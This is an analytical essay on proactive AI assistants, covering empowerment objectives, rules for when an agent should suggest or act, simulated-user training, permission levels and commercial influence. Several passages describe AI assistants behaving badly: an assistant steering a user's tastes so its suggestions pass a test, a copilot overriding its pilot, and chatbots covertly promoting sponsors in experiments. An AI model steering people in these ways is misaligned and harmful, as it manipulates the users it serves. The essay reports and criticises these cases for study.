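CoShop can score an assistant only because each user has a target. Empowerment objectives don't need one. They reward the assistant for increasing the user's control over what happens next, without estimating what she wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

where $a$ is the person's action and $s'$ is the state of the world some time later. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

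Suppose Mina can choose a concert, a dinner, a dance performance or a crime series, and always gets the evening she chooses. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If the assistant ignores her choice and picks one of the four at random, her evenings still vary, but her empowerment is zero because her choice doesn't affect which evening she gets.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train assistants. In one illustration, a robot can open four doors for a person. One door is too small for her and two lead to the same place, so opening all four empowers her no more than opening the right two. In the main experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward raised the share of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent, mainly because the copilot kept the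 craft steady enough to control. When the bonus was too large, however, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and landing would remove most of those possibilities.

When an assistant can identify the user's goal, pursuing that goal works better than pursuing empowerment. In a simulated grid where blocks trapped a person, an assistant that guessed her goal from two candidates always succeeded, and she needed about half as many steps as with the empowerment assistant. But when her real goal wasn't among the candidates, success fell to 55 per cent, while the empowerment assistant still always succeeded. The real goal is also missing from the candidates when an assistant has to help someone discover a new interest.

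Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the objective easier to compute by using effective empowerment, which measures how much influence people's actions actually have instead of the most they could have. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward across all possible goals, assuming each goal is equally likely. Their assistant also beat earlier methods in a cooperative cooking game, but the cooks it helped were simulated.

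The two definitions give different results for history B. If Mina spends 70 per cent of her evenings on crime series and 10 per cent on each of the other three options, her effective empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1.36. By the original definition it is still 2, since she could have any of the four if she asked, so only effective empowerment reflects the narrowing. But effective empowerment ignores her preferences, and it would drop just as much if she spent 70 per cent of her evenings on dance. It could also reward an assistant for changing those preferences, for example by persuading her to divide her time evenly between the four activities, whether or not she would enjoy that.

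### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code. Routine lines are easy to predict, so typing them gives a programmer little influence over the final program. The assistant should write those lines and stop where she has a real decision to make.

The assistant learned to write the longest continuation of a program whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, so the assistant learns to write those and leave the fourth to the programmer.

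With a simulated programmer, one small model trained this way succeeded more than twice as often as it did with the best alternative. In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted.

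This is good evidence that an assistant should stop early, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a theory. The rule amounts to suggesting only what the assistant can confidently predict, and a designer could adopt it without the theory. The rule may also work badly for leisure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take a person's predictable actions automatically. In history B, Mina's most predictable action is to start the next episode. The assistant would start it for her and would never propose the dance performance, because nothing in her past made that likely.

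### When more options don't help

People can have too many options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by how reliably she could reach each of many possible goals. For a single choice, and with the setting they recommend, the formula is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

where $C_g$ is the probability that she would reach goal $g$ if she wanted it. Two goals that she can certainly reach give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give 0 bits, so the measure favours reliable options over numerous ones.

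A long menu makes each goal less reliable because people make mistakes. Suppose Mina is nine times as likely to pick the evening she wants as any other particular evening on the list:

| Evenings on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 30 | 24% | 0.75 |

A menu of eight is best by this measure, and a menu of 30 is hardly better than a menu of two. Heitzig and Potham prove the general result but don't test it on real menus.

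The measure still counts goals that a person doesn't have. Mina has no interest in chess, but if the assistant adds a chess club to a menu of a concert and a dinner, her power rises from 0.70 to 1.01 bits, while her chance of getting the concert she wants falls from 90 to 82 per cent. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could weight goals by an estimate of what the person actually wants. That would fix the example. But if the assistant scores its success by the weights she will have later, it can raise its score by moving her toward goals that are easy to reach, which is the incentive that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

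Many valuable choices also close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday, and say that an assistant should not discourage the family from having the child. Alice wanted fewer options when she asked her assistant to refuse later requests for fast food. An assistant that maximized her options would have had a reason to keep fast food available.

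Users can also have control over outcomes without being able to use it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while success drops to zero. If someone secretly swapped the buttons in Mina's app, her empowerment would be the same because each button would still determine her evening, but she wouldn't get the evening she wanted.

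Designers must also decide whose control to increase. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same kind of measure to assess how capable AI agents are. Rewarding an assistant for its own score would encourage it to seek power. An assistant that serves only its user can still reduce other people's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that a bystander lost control in 27 to 96 per cent of simulated grid layouts, depending on the conditions. For example, Mina's assistant might keep her weekend open by leaving three friends waiting for an answer.

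Users' reports of feeling empowered are a poor measure of what they can do. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in three countries, who linked their continued use to feeling more capable. The researchers warn that this feeling may not turn into lasting ability. A model trained on people's approval is not a reliable measure either. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer more likely to disempower the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) instead scores the assistant's behaviour, with high scores for guiding a student without stating the answer. A direct test would check what the student can do the next day without the assistant.

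### Assisting someone who is still learning

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant work toward the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the person doesn't know it either and has to learn it from experience.

In a standard problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. On each play, the gambler can test a machine or use the one that has seemed best so far. In the assisted version, a person names a machine, the assistant decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. If she already knows the best machine and occasionally names another by mistake, the assistant does well by playing the one she names most often.

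The same rule can harm Mina if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose an evening of crime series is always worth 5 to her, while concerts vary but are worth 7 on average. Her first concert is dull and worth only 3, so she asks for crime series. The assistant then proposes only what she asks for most, and she never attends the second concert that would have corrected her impression. Each further request makes the assistant more confident that she prefers crime series.

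Chan and colleagues prove that a person who always asks for whatever has seemed best so far can get stuck like this forever. She could get stuck without an assistant too. But someone who sometimes tries things on a whim would eventually go to another good concert, unless her assistant treated the whim as a mistake and overrode it. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, assistants that assumed the person already knew what she liked did worse than no assistant for four of the five learning strategies tested.

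An assistant that allows for the person's learning behaves differently. In a version of the task where it could either act or let the person choose, the trained assistant first tried the options for her so that she could learn what they were like. It then watched what she chose before acting on its estimate of what she preferred. In a related result, Chan and colleagues prove that the pair will settle on the best option if the assistant keeps trying every option, less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent request. The proof assumes that she most often asks for the option that has been best on average so far.

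An assistant can also help more when the user reacts clearly to results. One simple strategy is to stay with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. It does poorly alone, but with a suitable assistant it did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy, because every choice showed the assistant whether the last result had been good. A user who drops a disappointing activity at once may therefore be easier to help than one who tries it three more times. Real people behave less regularly than these strategies, and the assistant has to know roughly how a person learns. When it had the wrong model of how the user learns, it often did harm.

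### What users can correct, and what it costs them

Users can also influence a system by refusing what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide rationally whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once a song by that singer starts, she listens for a long time, and a service that maximizes listening time gains nothing by going back to calm music.

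She can change this by refusing the singer's songs often enough. If they keep her listening for three hours and calm music keeps her for one, she must accept them less than a third of the time before the service gets more listening time by recommending calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that people who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the system toward their real interests, while people who don't end up serving the system's objective. People who truly prefer the tempting songs make this harder, because the service has to learn that she isn't one of them.

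A small extra effort, such as clicking a button that brings no direct benefit, can shorten this horizon considerably. It lets a person signal that she doesn't want more of something without refusing it. This result depends on the system interpreting the signal correctly and responding as well as it can, and Shirali has only modeled such a system mathematically. But the remedy is easy enough to test, and it would take Mina less effort than refusing crime series for weeks when she is tired.

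*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* examines a blunter method, in which a person clicks on recommendations less often each time she finds that her opinion has moved too far from where it began. She might go from clicking 80 per cent of the time to 40 and then 20. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original view, her clicking eventually falls to zero and the recommender loses its direct influence on her. She also misses anything worthwhile it would have shown her. Her friends still follow their own recommendations and can pass on the influence, since in the model other people's opinions can account for up to half of her own after she stops clicking.

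The rule also never restores her clicking. If she applied it to her tastes, she would resist a newly discovered taste as firmly as a bad habit.

### When teaching steers

An assistant that teaches also chooses what to teach. It could show Mina a thrilling clip of a dance performance and a dull one of a concert, both genuine. If the shop wants to sell boots with deep lugs, the assistant could explain at length why lug depth matters. The explanation would be true, but the buyer would then judge every boot by its lug depth.

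CoShop can't detect this kind of steering because a simulated user's preference about a feature always matches her target, whichever examples the assistant used. Once formed, the preference never changes. Chan and colleagues similarly assume that each option has a fixed average reward for the person to discover. Both models describe how to help someone find an answer that already exists, but Mina may not have had one about dance in February.

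The proposals suggest some safeguards. Complete catalogue descriptions, which improved results in CoShop, would also make it harder for an assistant to mention only what favours one item, although it would still choose which items to describe. Setting an exploration schedule in advance would give every option a fair trial, even if the assistant earned more from some. If the assistant made only one proposal a day, the list of options would have to be short, and someone would have to choose it.

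Empowerment protects users differently, because it doesn't reward the assistant for producing any particular taste. But it doesn't guarantee honesty. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might mislead people about how others will behave if this helped everyone reach more goals. They suggest penalizing the difference between how people expect one another to behave and what the assistant's model predicts.

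Researchers could also test whether the teaching itself shapes preferences by randomly giving two groups of newcomers different examples and explanations, with each set covering all the options. Each group would then see the other's material before choosing, so both would have the same information in a different order. Everyone would choose from the same menu, then choose again a month later. If each group still favoured the options its first examples had shown most favourably, the assistant's selection would have shaped their preferences. If the groups chose alike, the order would have mattered little, though both sets of material could still share a bias, especially if the same company had written them.

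## When an agent may suggest or act without being asked

Whatever its objective, a proactive assistant has to decide at each moment whether to speak. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed a rule for this decision: an agent should act only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. The user either has a certain goal or doesn't, and the agent either acts or stays out of the way. If $p$ is the probability that she has the goal, the agent should act when

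$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) \;>\; p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Here $u(A,G)$ is the value to her of the agent acting when she has the goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ is the value when she doesn't.

Suppose a suggestion that Mina wants is worth 10 to her, an unwanted one is worth −2, and silence is worth 0. The condition becomes $10p - 2(1-p) > 0$, so the assistant should speak if the chance that she wants the suggestion exceeds one in six. The threshold depends on her situation. If she is in a meeting and an unwanted suggestion is worth −10, the chance has to exceed one half. If an unwanted suggestion is worth −2 but tickets are about to sell out, so that silence is worth −5 when she wants the suggestion, the chance has to exceed only about 12 per cent.

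The agent can also ask before it acts. Suppose asking "Would you like an idea for tonight?" has a value of only 8 if the user wants one, because the question takes a moment, and −0.5 if she doesn't. Then the agent should stay silent when the chance that she wants an idea is below about 6 per cent, ask when it is between 6 and 43 per cent, and make its suggestion without asking when it is higher.

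Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. People took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If someone ignored the offer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes, or just set the thresholds for asking and acting.

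### Passing the test by changing the user

Horvitz takes the user's goal as given, which is reasonable for a scheduling program. LookOut could misjudge whether someone wanted to arrange a meeting, but it was unlikely to make them want one. An assistant that plans evenings can influence what the user wants, and therefore $p$.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in January that Mina wants another crime series. Suggesting one has an expected value of −0.8, so the assistant should keep quiet. Suppose also that twelve such suggestions would raise the chance to 70 per cent. Those twelve would have a total expected value of −9.6, and each later suggestion would have an expected value of 6.4. An assistant that applies the rule one evening at a time would never make the first suggestion, while one trained to maximize the same values over a whole season would start at once. By spring, each of its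 suggestions would easily pass Horvitz's test.

The assistant could also change the other numbers. If Mina gets so used to notifications that an unwanted one counts as a loss of 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold drops from one in six to one in 21. The assistant can then interrupt her far more often, though she never decided to allow this.

One fix is to calculate $p$ from the preferences Mina had before the assistant could influence them. This would remove the reward for the crime series campaign and still leave room for discovery. The assistant could make suggestions she would probably not want, because an unwanted suggestion does little harm compared with the benefit of a wanted one. If there was a 20 per cent chance in January that she would welcome a dance performance, the assistant could still propose it. As usual with initial preferences, the drawback is that the assistant would still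 rank dance below concerts in June.

### Practising on simulated people

Newer assistants learn from feedback when to make suggestions. Studies with real users are expensive and usually short, and badly timed suggestions can lead people to switch the assistant off. Some researchers therefore train assistants with simulated users instead.

*ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places 32 characters, each played by a language model, in a simulated home. Each character has a written persona covering personality, interests, daily plans and life goals. At regular intervals, the assistant sees what the character is doing and either recommends something or stays silent. Another language model scores the result from 0 to 4, with one point each for fit with the character's preferences, frequency of suggestions, timing, and tone and respect for privacy. In one example, the assistant suggests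 a book to a character who is enjoying an espresso. The book and the timing are right, but the character has had enough suggestions, so the score is 3.

The researchers based these criteria partly on a survey of 353 people. Graduate students judged about 91 per cent of the simulated ratings they checked to be reasonable. The assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 with training.

These characters can't acquire a new taste from the assistant. Kim and colleagues calculate the score as

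$$\text{Score}_t = \mathcal{E}(P, r, A_t, R_t, S_t)$$

where $P$ is the persona, $r$ is a scoring guide written to suit it, $A_t$ is the current activity, $R_t$ is the recommendation, and $S_t$ is a memory of the day so far. Only the memory registers what the assistant has done. A character can tire of suggestions by the afternoon, but the researchers write $P$ and $r$ in advance, and the formula has no route by which a suggestion could alter them.

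In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a week in the life of each of 1,000 personas, drawn from a pool that matches census data. They sorted the preferences the personas expressed into five categories: how much control people want to keep (such as "Always ask before purchases over $50"), when to interrupt, which areas of life matter most, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to different places. The assistant learns general patterns from this population, then adapts to one person on her own device, using simple feedback to adjust the model's internal activity without retraining it.

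In one study, 34 people preferred the personalized assistant's responses more often than the alternatives' responses. Their satisfaction, trust and comfort also rose over several sessions. The increases could mean that the assistant had learned what they wanted, that they had got used to it, or both.

Xuan and colleagues criticize earlier datasets for assuming that preferences are static, and their own dataset records each persona's preferences repeatedly. However, they present this as continuity across situations, which is different from letting the assistant change what a persona wants. Wanting fewer interruptions at work than at home is a stable preference that depends on the setting. A week would also be a short time to develop a taste for dance.

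An assistant gains nothing by trying to influence a simulated user who can't change, so it can learn good timing from such a user without learning to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans used fixed users like this as the comparison in their test for user tampering. But a score of 3.3 with fixed users provides no evidence about how the assistant would treat someone it could change. If the assistant continues to learn from real people's feedback after the simulation, as both teams intend, the incentive to influence users can return.

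Fixed personas may also discourage discovery. If Mina's persona, written in January, listed concerts and dinners, a simulated Mina might well not give the dance performance the point for preference. Even if she did, her fixed persona would keep her from growing to love dance, so the assistant would never learn that some unfamiliar suggestions become more valuable with time. Designers could add personas whose tastes develop with experience, but they would have to specify how, and the assistant would learn to exploit their assumptions.

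### From notifying to acting alone

A threshold for speaking doesn't settle how far the assistant may go once it has spoken. Mina's assistant could handle the dance performance in at least five ways:

| Level | What the assistant does | What Mina still does |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Mentions that there is a performance tonight | Decides whether it interests her and arranges everything |
| Suggest | Recommends it and gives reasons | Weighs the reasons and books |
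| Prepare | Reserves a seat and drafts a message to move her call | Checks the details, pays and sends the message |
| Act after approval | Asks for a yes, then buys the ticket and sends the message | Taps yes |
| Act alone | Buys the ticket and tells her afterwards | Cancels if she objects |

Current products mix these levels. The morning brief in Anthropic's Duet is mostly notification. When OpenAI launched dots, it told users to connect the apps a dot needs and define what it can do on its own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps in general. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything. The next allows reading without asking, and the third also allows low-risk actions. The loosest allows every supported action without asking, and OpenAI offers it only for some individual apps and accounts, not as a default for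 all apps.

As an extra check on purchases, the user reviews the shop, items, total and card before a dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, then authorizes the payment with her face or fingerprint, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026). By December, Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States could approve purchases this way, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

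Muse works similarly. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, so this caution makes commercial sense.

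All these permissions guard against a wrong email, a leaked document or an unwanted purchase. They don't limit what the assistant may suggest, how often it may repeat a suggestion, or which alternatives it may stop mentioning. Mina could choose the strictest setting for every app and still end up in history B, because suggestions she was free to decline led her to fill her evenings with crime series.

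### Approving each step of a gradual change

She did approve every one of those evenings. Whether that amounts to consent to the overall change depends on what her approvals covered.

There is a fairly strong case that it does. Mina is an adult, she could have said no on any evening, and everyone knows that habits build up. A diner who orders dessert every night can't blame the waiter for the result. But the comparison would be closer if the waiter had studied which desserts led the diner to order another the next day, and had gradually stopped mentioning the rest of the menu.

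The philosopher Warren Quinn described a puzzle in 1990 that shows why approving each step may not be enough. A man wears a device that passes a very weak electric current through his body. He can turn it up one setting at a time but never down, and he gets 10,000 dollars for each increase. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems worth accepting. At the highest settings he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. He has agreed to every step, but he would have refused the outcome if offered it as a whole.

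Mina's steps can be just as small. If each series she accepts raises the chance that she accepts the next by half a percentage point, eighty series raise it from 30 to 70 per cent, and she has no reason to object to any single one. Unlike the man in the puzzle, she can go back, but she may no longer mind what she has lost, while he still hates pain at the end. By the time she gives her approvals in June, the earlier evenings have already influenced her.

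More frequent prompts wouldn't help, because the trend isn't visible in any single prompt. They might also do harm. Executives at Meta told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving reflexively. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people also check an assistant's answers less carefully when they feel it has understood them.

To consent to a gradual change, she would need to see all of it at once. Once a month, the assistant could report that she now watches crime series five evenings a week, up from one, list the activities it had stopped proposing, and show what she had said in January about how she wanted to spend her time. It could then ask whether to continue. If she didn't answer, it would return to a wider mix of proposals instead of treating her silence as a yes. Some products already keep the necessary records. Meta says that Muse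 shows people everything it has done and plans to do, although a trend can be easy to miss in a complete list of actions.

### When someone else pays for the suggestion

Horvitz's rule counts only what a suggestion is worth to the user, but a company that earns a commission can also count its own gain. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Mina wants a concert tonight and a 50 per cent chance that she wants dinner at a partner restaurant. With the earlier values, the concert is worth 5.2 to her and the dinner 4. If the company adds 3 for each accepted dinner, the dinner's score rises to 5.5 and the assistant proposes it. She probably won't notice, because a dinner she has an even chance of wanting is a sensible suggestion. In the long run, the company also gains if she comes to prefer restaurants that pay commission.

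Meta's Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, told Axios that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Mark Zuckerberg wants Muse to earn money through transaction fees and subscriptions. Meta also promises not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. Its policy for its ordinary chatbot, Meta AI, is less strict. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with that chatbot as advertising signals, so someone who asked about a family holiday might later see hotel ads.

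A promise about data doesn't determine which products the assistant recommends. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of instructions for Muse, reported by the outlet State of Brand. Under these instructions, Muse checks at most three web stores per request, and users can pay inside the chat only for items from Meta's own catalogue. Well-known shops may be a sensible default for people who worry about fraud, but users can't discover a small shop through Muse if Muse never checks it. Easy payment also gives Meta's catalogue an advantage, even if no seller pays for a recommendation.

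OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan in the United States. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and prevent them from influencing what ChatGPT recommends. It also said it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The test left out the more expensive plans, the ones that now include dots.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Claude could still help people buy things, but the user, not an advertiser, should start the interaction. This principle is harder to apply to a proactive agent such as Duet, which starts some interactions itself, than to a chatbot that waits for questions.

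### Experiments with sponsored answers

Breaking such promises could be profitable, and users might not notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which about 2,000 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a conversational assistant. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the search engine gave those books better placement, 22 per cent of people chose one, barely more than would be expected by chance. When the assistant tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61 per cent did. Most people didn't detect the promotion, and labelling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce its effect. When the researchers told the assistant to conceal its aim, fewer than one person in ten noticed.

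The sponsored books were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. The experiments do not show that people ended up with books they disliked, or that their taste changed. Someone with no firm plans may enjoy a sponsored novel as much as any other. If Mina has no firm plans, an assistant could likewise direct her toward paying partners without making any one evening much less satisfying.

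An earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with labelled ads or with unlabelled ads woven into its answers. People had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

Models will also favour a sponsor against the user's interest if their instructions encourage it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) reports a test in which xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option 83 per cent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The researchers had given the model a reason to promote the sponsor, and newer models have since replaced it. These experiments measure how well such influence works when someone wants it to, not how often it happens in products whose makers have ruled it out.

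### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and human agency has been one of its five values since October 2026. A more specific version from February 2025 forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. This rule would cover an assistant in history B that deliberately stopped mentioning concerts, but it would be harder to apply if concerts had dropped in a ranking that nobody designed to exclude them.

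Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with engagement and reliance. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to maximize how much they use it. People should return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, without feeling compelled to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

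On its own, that standard would not protect Alice, who came to approve of her assistant's soothing. But Anthropic also has a test for how Claude influences people. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Alice's assistant would fail this test if it had to hide why it was reassuring her. The test works less well for influence the assistant can't detect in itself, such as a habit it picked up from ratings.

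The documents also cover only how a model should answer and act. Product teams decide how many notifications to send, which shops to search and what to measure. Training can work against the documents too, for example if a company trains on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with a risk of disempowerment.

### European rules on manipulation and profiling

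The European Union has binding rules on some of this, and they became more relevant on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Nobody has to prove that the company intended the distortion. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break it have risked fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

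Alice might have a case if the soothing damaged her health. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time in its passage on people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. Mina almost certainly has no case, because too many crime series aren't a significant harm and, according to the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The ban therefore covers the worst cases of steering but not most gradual steering. Hidden sponsorship is easier to challenge under the older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits traders from misleading consumers by concealing commercial intent.

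The Digital Services Act takes a different approach to feeds. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This has applied to the largest services since 2023. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling permanently, because the apps kept returning people to the profiled one. This right is useful, but the experiment on X suggests that leaving an algorithmic feed may not undo its effects.

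Article 38 probably doesn't apply to personal assistants. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, but an assistant writes a private message to one person. A service might instead qualify as a search engine, though that category fits an agent that searches the web on request better than one that suggests how to spend the evening. Lawmakers could extend the idea by requiring assistants to offer suggestions that don't use stored information about the user. Mina would then get the same list of events as everyone else in her city. The list might well include the dance performance, but it wouldn't mention that the music was by the composer she plays while cooking.
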